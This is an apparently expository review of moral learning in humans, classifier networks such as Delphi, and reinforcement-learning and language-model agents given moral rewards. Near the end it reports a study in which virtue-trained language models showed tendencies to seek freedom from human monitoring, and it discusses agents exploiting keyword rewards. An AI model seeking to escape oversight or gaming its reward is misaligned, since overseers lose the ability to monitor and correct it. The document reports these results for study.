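The studies so far concern learning about particular acts, but people may also learn whether to trust rules or their own estimates of costs and benefits. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this with 2,328 people. Participants made 13 choices in realistic dilemmas and saw the outcome of each. For one group, the choice favoured by cost–benefit reasoning always turned out well, and following the moral rule always turned out badly. For the other group, the outcomes were reversed.

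In the first experiment, cost–benefit choices rose from 51.8% to 68.2% in the group where those choices succeeded and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% in the other group. The difference between the groups grew from about 4 to 24 percentage points, a large change after so few decisions.

Maier and colleagues explain this by applying the same kind of rule as before to strategies. After each decision, people judge how right or wrong it was. The difference between this judgement and the value they had attached to the strategy is a "moral prediction error", which makes them trust the strategy more or less next time. They could instead have learned something simpler, such as that acting is better than doing nothing. To test this, the researchers used some dilemmas in which cost–benefit reasoning favoured acting and others in which it favoured holding back. Many participants' choices fitted learning about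 strategies better than learning about acts.

The effects also carried over to decisions about donating real money. Participants might have been trying to please the researchers, so the last experiment tested them again in what they thought was a study by someone else. Among those who had learned about strategies, the effects carried over to that study too.

The theory assumes that people can already tell a good result from a bad one, because the learning signal is their own moral evaluation. The experimenters also chose at random which strategy would succeed, so although participants had good reason to adapt within the experiment, their experience was poor evidence about which strategy works better elsewhere.

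*A computational theory of learning moral weights* extends the approach to whose welfare people take into account. Its simulated agents give more weight to someone's welfare if considering it has turned out better than expected. Some learn in markets, which reward cooperation with strangers, and others in environments that reward exploitation. The simulations don't show whether people learn this way.

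### A moral two-step task

The experiments by Maier and colleagues left open whether people learned about strategies in a model-free or a model-based way. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025) tested this by combining the two-step task with a dilemma. Its 130 participants each made 125 decisions about a runaway wagon full of explosives and germs. They could send it towards a reservoir, which could give about 100 people a disease that kills 2% of them, or down a closed track, where it could kill a colleague. Cost–benefit reasoning favours the closed track, since one death is fewer than the expected two. The rule against killing and the company's instruction to obey closure signs both favour the reservoir. Either choice could also turn out to be harmless, and 30% of the time a system error sent the wagon the other way.

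Tahmasebi and colleagues found signs of both model-free and model-based learning. The effect of the outcome, which indicates model-free learning, had an odds ratio of 1.08, where 1 would mean no effect. The interaction between outcome and transition, which indicates model-based learning, had an odds ratio of 1.09. The table shows how often people repeated their previous choice.

| | After a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
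|---|---|---|
| **Wagon went where they sent it** | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| **System error sent it the other way** | 88.6% | 88.7% |

People repeated their choice almost nine times out of ten, whatever the outcome. Even when the wagon went where they had sent it, a death or an outbreak changed that rate by only about 3 percentage points. The effects may be so much smaller than in the earlier experiments partly because outcomes were less reliable. Neither destination ever had more than a 75% chance of a good result, whereas one of the strategies in the earlier study always worked.

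After a system error, the outcome made no difference. This is what should happen if model-free and model-based learning pull in opposite directions and cancel out. But the same figures could come from people who ignored system errors because the result wasn't their doing. They would learn only when the wagon went where they had sent it, and the analysis would count this as a mixture of both kinds of learning. Tahmasebi and colleagues fitted a computational model to each participant and found an average model-based weight of 45%, but the model allowed only for mixtures of the two, so it can't rule this explanation out. They themselves acknowledge that some participants may have learned about the two tracks rather than about moral strategies, because every trial used the same dilemma.

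### Three objections

Ayars raised three objections to Cushman's theory before any of these learning experiments appeared. The first is that aversion is different from moral condemnation. Suppose Sam is at the café he visits every morning when an armed robber threatens the customers. The prediction error is enormous, and Sam may never want to enter a café again, but he won't think that people who do are behaving badly. Similarly, people who hated pointing a fake gun at an experimenter presumably didn't think it was immoral.

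Aversion alone does not produce a moral verdict, and Ayars suggests that people must also recognise that the act breaks a rule. Perhaps people condemn pushing the man because it breaks a rule against intentional harm and also feels awful. Model-free learning would still contribute, but the theory would lose much of its appeal, which was that it could explain such verdicts without assuming that people have moral rules in their heads.

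The later experiments don't answer this objection. Participants in Lockwood and colleagues' study learned to avoid pictures that led to shocks, which doesn't show that they would condemn someone else for choosing those pictures. Maier and colleagues come closer to answering it, because learning in their experiments affected people's moral convictions. But their participants were already judging each decision as right or wrong, and learned from those judgements.

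Ayars's second objection is that people with different histories don't seem to reach different verdicts. Boys use more physical force and watch more violence than girls, and poorer people encounter more violence than richer people, yet all these groups condemn pushing the man. In a study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to accept such sacrifices, although on Cushman's theory their worse experiences with force should make them less willing. Children as young as three condemn pushing. The theory also predicts that people will mind typical kinds of harm more than unusual ones, but they object just as much to pushing the man with a long pole.

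A defender could reply that the aversion forms once a person passes a low threshold of experience, and that almost everyone passes it early. Ayars considers this reply and asks for evidence that such a threshold exists, but none of the later experiments provides it.

Both studies support the more general claim that a person's history can change their moral choices. Maier and colleagues assigned histories at random, so differences in upbringing or temperament can't explain why the groups diverged. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* reports that people learned arbitrary moral rules from feedback within 30 trials. But neither study traces anyone's judgment about the footbridge case to childhood experiences in the playground. If anything, they make the agreement about that case more puzzling, because if 13 outcomes can shift people's choices this much, we might expect lifelong differences in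 exposure to violence to produce some disagreement.

The last objection concerns the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Cushman compares the subgoal of harming a person with the subgoal of diverting a train, and harming people plausibly has a worse history. But whoever flips the switch also knows that it will kill someone, so Ayars argues that the right comparison is between harm that people intend and harm that they only foresee. It is much less clear that these have different histories, because the victim suffers either way and people usually punish both. For example, a child who grabs a toy from a shelf, knowing that the others will fall and break, still gets into trouble.

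Cushman could reply that model-free learning attaches values to goals but not to foreseen side effects. Ayars examined a 2015 study in which people learned habits of choosing goals, but the participants also foresaw the outcomes they were aiming for, so the study couldn't show whether model-free learning attaches values only to goals or also to other foreseen outcomes.

This objection is weaker against Crockett's theory, since pruning depends on where the harm comes in the plan and not on how similar acts turned out before. But the later experiments test neither explanation. The questionnaire that Lockwood and colleagues used to measure rejection of harm asks both about harming innocent people as a necessary means and about innocent people dying as "collateral damage", so the correlation they found can't separate the two kinds of harm. A direct test would give intended and foreseen harms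 the same history of punishment, then check whether people still develop a stronger aversion to the intended ones.

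## Networks trained on human moral verdicts

While the participants in Maier and colleagues' experiments learned from the outcomes of their own choices, a network can learn more directly from people's moral verdicts. Researchers collect descriptions of acts that people have labelled right or wrong, then train the network until its outputs match the labels.

### From labelled cases to verdicts

Networks take numbers as input, so the researcher first has to encode each case. In a toy example with two features, killing and self-defence, each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The simplest network multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the researcher wants an output of 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones, and both weights start at zero.

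After each case, the procedure works out the error, which is the desired output minus the actual one. It then changes the weight of every feature present by α times the error. This is the prediction-error rule again, with a human label in place of the reward. With α = 0.2, the first two cases go like this:

| Case | Desired output | Actual output | Error | New weight for killing | New weight for self-defence |
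|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Killing in self-defence | 1 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

After many more passes through the two cases, the weights settle at −1 for killing and 2 for self-defence, which give the desired output in both cases. The researcher then tests the network on new cases, because it could do well on the training cases just by memorising them. An act of self-defence that kills nobody gives an output of 2, so the network classes it as permissible.

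Larger networks have hidden units between the input and the output, which let the effect of one feature depend on the others. Training still works by measuring errors and adjusting weights to reduce them.

### Jack, Jill and the violinist

The philosopher Marcello Guarini used a small network of this kind, the Moral Case Classifier, in *Moral case classification and the nonlocality of reasons* (2013). It classifies stories in which Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with motives and consequences drawn from a stock of 14 phrases. The network takes in a story one phrase at a time through eight input units, which feed 24 hidden units. Another 24 units store a copy of the hidden units' values and feed it back in with the next phrase, so the network keeps a running record of the story. A single output unit gives the verdict.

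Guarini compared training networks to give a verdict only at the end of the story with training them to give one after every phrase, based on the story so far. The second method was always faster, and some networks could learn only that way.

In the debate about abortion, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that you wake up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. She argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman who is pregnant because of rape may have an abortion. Some critics replied that disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, while abortion kills.

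Following the critics, Guarini labelled allowing a death as permissible and killing as impermissible when the act freed someone from an imposed burden. The 59 training cases included only four of each kind. The 267 test cases included 33 of each, and the network gave the expected verdict on all 66 of these test cases.

People sometimes reclassify a case after noticing that it resembles another, as some of Thomson's readers did. The network has part of what it would need to do the same. Guarini treated the values of the hidden units as a point in a 24-dimensional space and measured how far one case of killing to escape a burden lay from the permissible and impermissible cases, using a distance that accounts for each group's spread. The case was closer to the permissible group, although the network classified it as impermissible.

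But the network can't use this resemblance to revise a verdict, because it only classifies. Guarini suggests that revision would take a second, more reflective process that could put the resemblance into words and feed its conclusions back. Without one, somebody has to change the label and retrain the network. Guarini also accepts that a different measure of distance might give different results, and he knew of no evidence about which measure fits human judgements of similarity.

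### Does moral judgement need principles?

Guarini wanted to understand human moral reasoning, not to build a machine to make decisions. His earlier chapter, *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), places the work in a dispute between generalists, who stress principles, and particularists, who stress individual cases. The two sides can agree about which acts are wrong and still disagree about how to reason about them.

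A moral principle can take a strong or a weak form. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard, every killing is wrong. If it is a contributory standard, killing always counts against an act, but something else, such as self-defence, can outweigh it. Dancy rejects both forms, holding that a feature that counts against one act may count in favour of another. When critics asked how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, he pointed to networks that learn from cases.

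Nobody programmed a moral principle into Guarini's network, so in one sense it does what Dancy hoped. But Guarini argues that contributory standards best describe its behaviour. The network classified "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence given, as impermissible. When Guarini replaced the verb with a meaningless pattern and added that someone gained freedom from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. In its verdicts, killing therefore seems to count against an act and freedom from a burden in its favour.

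The arrangement of the cases inside the network weakens a possible reply from Dancy's defenders, that the two features might still work as an indivisible whole when they occur together. Along the dimension on which the cases varied most, killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, escaping a burden and relieving extreme suffering moved it the other way. Treating the features as an indivisible whole would not explain this pattern.

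For Guarini, premeditation usually makes a killing worse, but careful planning in a defensive war might make killing less bad by keeping it under control. He therefore defends a middle position in which a feature always counts in the same direction but its strength varies. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), he had already argued that useful standards must be short and simple enough for people to survey.

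This is good evidence about the network but weak evidence about morality, because Guarini chose the phrases and the labels. If killing counts against an act in every training case, it will naturally do so in the network too. Asking for a verdict after every phrase may also lead a network to give each phrase its own weight. A fairer test of Dancy's view would include features that can count for or against an act, such as enjoyment, which might make a kind act better and a cruel one worse.

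### Evolving a network with moral dispositions

In *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), Howard and Muntean proposed combining networks with artificial evolution. Their agent would learn patterns from data on human behaviour instead of following rules, and develop stable dispositions, much as a person acquires virtues through practice. They regard this as a form of both particularism and virtue ethics.

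In artificial evolution, a program creates many networks, scores each one, and makes altered copies of the best. NEAT, a method Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, evolves the structure of the networks as well as their weights. In *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (2016), Howard and Muntean argue that evolving networks is a promising way to build their agent.

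Howard and Muntean wrote code for the model in MATLAB and offered it, with the data, to other researchers. But they only briefly assessed the extension to NEAT and their example, which is based on Garrett Hardin's lifeboat metaphor. Their work is mainly a proposal about what a moral agent could be.

It also gives an answer to Wallach's question about how to define the survival of the "most moral". The networks that best fit the data on what people typically do would survive. This makes scoring straightforward, but it assumes that typical behaviour is a good guide to what is moral.

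### Delphi and its textbook

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a far larger network, Delphi, on verdicts about everyday life. Delphi takes a description of an act and returns a short verdict, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". It also classifies each act as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual).

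The team took its method from John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. They started with Unicorn, a language model with 11 billion weights and extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million examples. The table uses the counts in *Can machines learn morality?*

| Source | What it contains | Examples in the Norm Bank |
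|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about situations from Reddit, an advice column and short stories | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Stories with a moral and an immoral way of reaching the same goal | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of acts, with a label for the less ethical one | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Social media posts with labels for offensiveness | 28,242 |
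| ETHICS | Short scenarios chosen to be uncontroversial | 20,948 |

Social Chemistry supplies 87% of the Norm Bank's 1.7 million examples but contains only about 292,000 rules of thumb. The team turned each rule into several examples by rewording it as a question, reversing it, or adding background, so the Norm Bank holds far fewer independent opinions than examples.

### How accurate Delphi was

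The table gives results on examples the team kept out of training. In the two-class column, "good" and "discretionary" count as the same answer. The team tested GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, with and without examples in its prompt.

| | Correct class out of three | Correct class out of two | Verdicts that people found plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delphi** | 80.4% | 93.5% | 91.2% |
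| **GPT-3 with 30 examples** | 49.9% | 68.9% | 83.9% |
| **GPT-3 with no examples** | 41.7% | 52.3% | not tested |
| **Always giving the commonest class** | 40.6% | 66.1% | not tested |

Delphi's headline accuracy of 92.8% is the average of the 91.2% in the last column and a score of 94.3% on statements to which Delphi answers yes or no. In both cases, three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. That is an easier test than predicting what people would say without seeing Delphi's answer. When Delphi had to choose among all three classes, it disagreed with the label about one time in five.

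Jiang and colleagues contrast the 92.8% with 60.2% for GPT-3, but the lower figure is for GPT-3 with no examples, and it measures classification instead of plausibility. With 30 examples, GPT-3 reached 82.8% on the plausibility measure. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) reports 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples. The team concludes that general training isn't enough and that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

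Another of their results weakens the case for using a huge set of moral training examples. With only 0.1% of the examples, or about 1,400, the network reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% when trained on all of them. Much of the necessary information was probably in the language model already, and a little training brought it out.

Delphi's verdicts change with context, which is more impressive than a good average score. Its verdict on mowing the lawn late at night is "it's rude", but "it's okay" if you live in the middle of nowhere. On 259 situations the team wrote to test this, Delphi scored 88.7% and the best version of GPT-3 scored 75.4%.

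### Whose verdicts Delphi learned

The crowdworkers behind the Norm Bank were mostly educated, white Americans. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires and found that its answers broadly matched what psychologists know about such people. Delphi ranked personal autonomy above religion and community, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. It agreed with every item about valuing everyone's welfare equally, but with none that endorsed harming someone for the greater good, such as torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb.

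Delphi also handled small differences in wording badly. It almost always agreed with statements like "sometimes I am proud of my country", even though most people would take this to imply "but not always". Fraser and colleagues had to write several mild disagreements with each statement to find out how strongly Delphi agreed with it.

Delphi's accuracy on the customs of other cultures was uneven. According to Jiang and colleagues, it correctly classified a greeting kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also classified eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people consider it unclean.

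### What the public found

The team put Delphi online on 14 October 2021, and people began posting its mistakes almost immediately. TechRadar ran a headline about a chatbot that justified sacrificing colonists to create a biological weapon, "if it creates jobs". The team later listed "mass genocide for greater good" and "black people walking towards you at night" among the kinds of queries Delphi got wrong. They changed the website to make clear that Delphi was a research demonstration, and released updates to stop racist and sexist verdicts.

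Delphi could be highly accurate and still produce these failures. The public sent it more than four million queries, so even the error rate of about 7% in the team's own test would have meant nearly 300,000 bad answers. The actual rate was probably higher, because many users were trying to provoke errors and the Norm Bank contained little about weighing atrocities against benefits.

The team then tested Delphi for bias more systematically. They combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement by Delphi as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and with 6.1% of those about groups defined by social or economic status, such as poor or homeless people. When the team changed the statements to say that people *should* have these rights, the overall figure fell to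 0.2%. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have been about whether people have these rights in practice rather than whether they deserve them.

### Correcting the crowd

Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. For Delphi+, they selected 78,131 queries from the public website, had at least three crowdworkers check the answers to each, and added the results to the training data. This reduced the disagreements about human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%.

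The other remedy, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit rules. It takes a query such as "mass genocide for greater good", rewords it and splits it into parts. Delphi then gives a verdict on each version and each part, rating "achieve a greater good" as positive and "mass genocide" as negative. Delphi-Hybrid adds verdicts from rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten principles of common morality, which include not killing and not causing pain.

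Some of these verdicts contradict each other. An optimisation procedure looks for a consistent set that keeps as many of them as possible. It gives verdicts on the whole query three times as much weight as those on its parts or from the rules. The majority of the remaining verdicts decides the answer. Delphi's own verdict on genocide for the greater good was neutral, and the hybrid's was negative.

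The hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the public, but 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. Its greater advantage is that a person can see which rules and partial verdicts led to an answer, and correct them.

Rawls came to think that ethics must "work from both ends", with principles correcting common judgements as well as the reverse. But someone has to choose the principles, and different ones could produce different verdicts. Jiang and colleagues say that using Gert's rules doesn't mean endorsing them, and that other rules would also work in the program.

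### A description or a norm?

Within weeks of Delphi's release, Talat, Blix and colleagues criticised it in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They pointed out that Delphi's developers called their data diverse without showing that the crowdworkers differed in background or moral outlook. Some of the data wasn't about morality. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is sensible health advice but not really a moral judgement.

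The main objection to Delphi in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) would apply even if the data were perfect. Jiang and colleagues called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, but Talat and colleagues argue that a system that issues moral judgements is normative whatever its makers call it, because a moral judgement is a claim about how things ought to be. A description of people's opinions should include their disagreements, but a system that has to give one verdict can't include them, so it presents the average view as the correct one.

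Talat and colleagues compare this with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close. Averaging worked there because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. Answers to moral questions can't be checked this way, and in parts of Europe the average view would support discrimination against Roma people. Societies have changed their minds about slavery and homosexuality through dissent and debate, in which a trained network can't take part. Talat and colleagues also worry about responsibility, because crowdworkers neither control nor answer for the verdicts a network derives from their work.

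Jiang and colleagues reply that they set out only to describe people's moral judgements. *Can machines learn morality?* states that they are "not trying to develop a prescriptive morality", and that drawing prescriptive conclusions from those judgements would require further arguments. In 2025 they added that moral disagreement doesn't make the project hopeless, because research in law, anthropology and psychology has found important similarities between people's moral systems. They accept that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions, but argue that starting from many people's judgements leaves less room for researchers to impose their own values.

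A pollster can predict that most of a town will condemn a marriage without condemning it, so Talat and colleagues go too far if they mean that nobody can predict moral judgements without making them. But Delphi's answers read like judgements rather than predictions. If 60% of people would call an act wrong and 40% would call it fine, a program that returns only the most likely answer will output "it's wrong" every time. Reporting the expected split, and whose opinions it represents, would meet much of this objection.

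This reply would not fully answer the objection, because the team also used Delphi to steer other systems. In one experiment, a story-writing program proposed several next sentences, and Delphi's scores determined which to keep. In that role, its verdicts work as a norm. The bias tests also need a standard from outside the data, since the team assumed that everyone should have every human right and counted any disagreement as a mistake. The assumption is a good one, but it is a moral commitment, and evidence about what crowdworkers think can't replace it. Appealing to shared values doesn't help either, because people can also share a prejudice.

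### What agreement with people can show

Delphi's accuracy shows that everyday moral verdicts follow patterns that a network can learn from text without a programmer writing down any principles. This supports Dancy's idea that someone could learn from cases alone. It doesn't show that moral judgement lacks principles, since Guarini found that a network can behave as if it had standards that nobody programmed into it.

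High accuracy also doesn't show why a model reached a verdict. Delphi might label "helping a friend spread fake news" as wrong because it has learned something about deception and harm, or because "fake news" usually appears beside disapproving words. Researchers need other tests to find out whether the right considerations produced the verdict.

Accuracy also cannot show that the labels are right. A network trained on the moral verdicts of a slave-owning society could match Delphi's 92.8% accuracy while classifying slavery as acceptable.

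## Agents trained with moral rewards

Unlike Delphi, which only judges actions, some artificial agents take them. Researchers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and reward. Some have tried to make such agents behave morally by adding a moral term to the reward.

### Writing a moral reward

The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. In a common method called Q-learning, it stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and updates that value after every move:

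Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The update rule adds an estimate of future reward to the prediction-error rule that psychologists use to model human learning. The agent moves at random at first, then picks the action with the highest value more and more often.

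In a game, R is normally the player's own payoff. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi replaced it with rewards based on moral theories. Their utilitarian agent receives

R = own payoff + opponent's payoff

Their norm-following agent, which they call deontological, receives

R = −5 if it defects and the opponent cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise

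The table works out both rewards for one round of their Prisoner's Dilemma, assuming that the opponent cooperated in the round before.

| | Agent's own payoff | Utilitarian reward | Norm-following reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 |
| **Only the opponent defects** | 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0 |
| **Only the agent defects** | 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | −5 |
| **Both defect** | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | −5 |

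Whatever the opponent does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent gets 1 more by defecting and a utilitarian agent gets 1 more by cooperating. The utilitarian agent's rewards therefore don't form a Prisoner's Dilemma, and its cooperation can't explain how self-interested players might come to cooperate. The evolutionary models address that question, while these experiments test how agents behave once someone has given them a moral aim.

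Tennant and colleagues also built a kind agent, which gets a reward of 5 whenever it cooperates, and an equality-seeking agent, whose reward is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between the two payoffs to their sum. The equality-seeking agent gets 1 whether both players cooperate or both defect, and 0.4 if only one defects. A mixed agent combines kindness and equality.

### Who cooperates with whom

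Tennant and colleagues paired every type of agent with every other type, including a selfish one, for 10,000 rounds and repeated each pairing 100 times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the utilitarian, norm-following, kind and mixed agents learned to cooperate with one another every time. Selfish agents learned to defect against everyone and exploited these four types in every run.

A utilitarian agent has no reason to stop cooperating with a selfish one. It gets a payoff of 1 per round while the selfish agent gets 4, but defecting would lower their total from 5 to 4.

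The norm-following agent's continued cooperation with defectors is harder to explain. Its reward is 0 for either move when the opponent defected last time, so the norm allows it to retaliate. All values in the experiment started at zero and this agent's rewards are never positive, so under the update rule both moves against a recent defector keep a value of exactly zero. Something other than the reward must have led the agent to keep cooperating, presumably the way the program breaks ties. Its failure to retaliate therefore isn't good evidence about the norm of conditional cooperation, which tit-for-tat also follows without letting defectors exploit it for long.

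Equality-seekers did better against selfish agents because they defected too. But they defected against each other in half the runs and exploited the four cooperative types in 15–20% of runs. That exploitation faded when Tennant and colleagues trained them for longer.

The game's payoffs also mattered. In a Stag Hunt where mutual cooperation had a payoff of 5 and exploiting a cooperator only 4, selfish agents cooperated with most of the moral types in over 55% of runs. They still exploited cooperators in up to 43% of runs, although cooperating would have earned them more. Some of the results are therefore weak evidence about the agents' values, because the agents hadn't learned what was best for them.

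### When agents choose their partners

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, studied populations of 16 agents, each of which chose a partner after seeing everyone's latest move. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each other type. The payoffs were slightly different, in that a cooperator whose partner defected got 0 and two defectors got 1 each.

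Cooperation reached about 70% in populations where most agents were utilitarian or kind. It settled at about 60% where most were norm-followers. The norm-followers themselves cooperated almost all the time, but they had learned to choose defectors as partners.

The reward explains this, because an agent can break the norm only against someone who cooperated last time, which makes a recent defector the safest partner. The agents made a random move 5% of the time, so a norm-follower defected by accident in about 2.5% of its games. These slips lowered its reward by an average of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 per game against recent cooperators, but had no effect on it against recent defectors. The norm-followers' reward didn't include their own game payoffs, so they had no incentive to avoid being exploited, and they earned the lowest payoffs of any type. The aggressive agents they picked did especially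 well.

Tennant and colleagues call this behaviour self-sabotaging and attribute it to a narrowly defined norm. A person could similarly avoid breaking promises by dealing only with people to whom they owed nothing. Selfish agents cooperated most, about 40% of the time, when equality-seekers were the majority.

### Moral rewards for language models

The same group later used moral rewards to fine-tune language models, or train existing models further. The model read a description of a repeated social dilemma and chose a move. Because a language model takes in any game as text, what it learns in one game might affect how it plays others. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) report that the trained model applied its moral framework to similar games, but argue that the games were too alike to establish that it had generalised. They also object that the rewards covered only the model's choices,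 not its reasoning.

MoralReason uses dilemmas in ordinary language rather than games. An and Du took 680 scenarios on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two options. In one, a soldier can kill or refuse to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, reasoned through every scenario three times, as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and its choices became the labels. In the soldier's case, it chose killing as a utilitarian and refusing under the other two frameworks.

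An and Du kept the 171 scenarios in which the frameworks disagreed and used 119 for training and 50 others for testing. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for each framework. An answer scored 3 points for choosing the option with the right label, −1 for the other option and −3 for an unclear decision. It also scored 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that came from a list associated with the framework, up to 2 points. The test prompts didn't mention any framework.

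| Framework | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| **Deontological** | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| **Virtue ethics** | 0.586 | 0.586 |

Training clearly changed how the first two models decided unseen cases. Training for virtue ethics lowered the score, which An and Du attribute to the model's existing leaning towards virtue.

The scores are less precise than they look. An and Du put the three frameworks' results through a formula that exaggerates differences and makes the scores add up to 1, so they are not percentages of correct decisions. With one plausible setting of that formula, a model that agreed with the utilitarian labels 80% of the time and with each of the other two sets of labels 20% of the time would score 0.91. An and Du also used scores on the test scenarios to pick the best point in training for each model, which inflates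 the results. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

A model could also look fairly utilitarian just by preferring the second option. The deontological label falls on the first option in 74.7% of scenarios, and the utilitarian label in 58.5%. That gap can come only from scenarios where the frameworks disagree, which are about a quarter of the total. If the percentages cover the whole dataset, the utilitarian label falls on the second option in roughly two thirds or more of the disagreements. Swapping the order of the options would be an easy way to check for this shortcut.

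### What the keyword reward tests

An and Du wanted the keyword reward to teach the reasoning behind each framework, but they made it too small to compensate for a wrong decision. A wrong choice with every keyword earns at most −1 + 2 = 1, less than the 3 earned by a right choice with no keywords.

But the keyword reward checks only whether certain words appear. If "duty" were on the list, a model would earn the same 0.3 for explaining which duty applies as for mentioning duty and then ignoring it. The training method makes this worse. The model generates four answers to a scenario, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. When all four make the same choice, they get the same points for it, so their scores differ only by the keyword reward and the model learns to use more of the listed words.

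The results on unseen scenarios are therefore evidence about the model's decisions, but they don't show whether it reached them by utilitarian or deontological reasoning. An and Du don't report results for a model trained without the keyword reward, so it's unclear whether the reward helped. They suggest replacing it with measures that are sensitive to meaning.

### The case for training dispositions

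In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025), Ghasemi and Crowley criticised the two usual ways of making such agents ethical. Rules and constraints must be written in advance, so they cope badly with ambiguous or changing situations, and an agent can comply with them without acquiring any lasting habits. Rewards usually combine several moral considerations into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them and encourages agents to increase that number in unintended ways, as the norm-followers did when they chose defectors.

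They also point out that moral considerations have no common scale. Tennant and colleagues' mixed agent illustrates this. Suppose it gives weight β to equality and 1 − β to kindness, and its opponent defects. If kindness counts as 1, cooperating earns a reward of 0.4β + (1 − β) and defecting earns β, so in a single round the agent does better to cooperate as long as β is below 0.625. If kindness counts as 5, as it does for the purely kind agent, the limit rises to about 0.89. At β = 0.8, the choice of units alone would decide whether the agent cooperates. Tennant and colleagues put both virtues on a scale from 0 to 1, but no moral theory dictates that choice.

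Ghasemi and Crowley propose training agents to have virtues instead, meaning dispositions that last when incentives, partners or circumstances change. Agents would learn these dispositions partly by observing others, including imperfect examples. Each value would have its own reward, which would keep the trade-offs between values visible. Researchers would test whether a disposition lasts when they reverse the incentives or swap the agent's partners.

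Another part of the proposal is a penalty for departing from a template of virtuous behaviour. The agent maximises

expected reward − λL

where L is the average squared difference between the agent's probabilities of choosing each action and the template's. Suppose the template is honest 90% of the time, and the agent, which can only be honest or dishonest, is honest half the time. Each probability is off by 0.4, so L is 0.16, and with λ = 10 the agent loses 1.6.

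Other researchers had already tried this penalty in a simple role-playing game inspired by *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border inspector. According to Ghasemi and Crowley, the agent acted honestly more often as λ increased, and came close to the template when λ was large. This shows that the penalty works, but it is a weak test of lasting virtue, since the game had only one agent and the penalty was part of what the agent was trained to minimise. Ghasemi and Crowley report no experiments of their own, and their full proposal appears to be untested. They also ask whether any such method can avoid turning ethics back into a single number. The penalty does not, because λ sets how much reward a given amount of virtue is worth.

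Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, tested a related idea on language models. They fine-tuned models, without using rewards, on answers revised to fit a set of principles based on Aristotle's ethics. These models did especially well at refusing harmful requests. But with more training, they showed stronger tendencies that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, such as seeking freedom from human monitoring. Models trained to be subordinate to people showed these tendencies least but were the easiest to misuse. The experiment suggests that training a model to be virtuous may make it more independent than its designer wanted, though it didn't test whether the virtues last.

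### Who chooses the norm

In their 2024 study, Tennant and colleagues also trained agents with inverted moral rewards. One type received a reward of 5 for defecting against someone who had just cooperated, and another received the negative of the two players' total payoff. Populations mostly of the second type cooperated least, because mutual defection gives the lowest total. The learning rule is the same whichever acts are rewarded, as it is for a child whose parents praise bullying.

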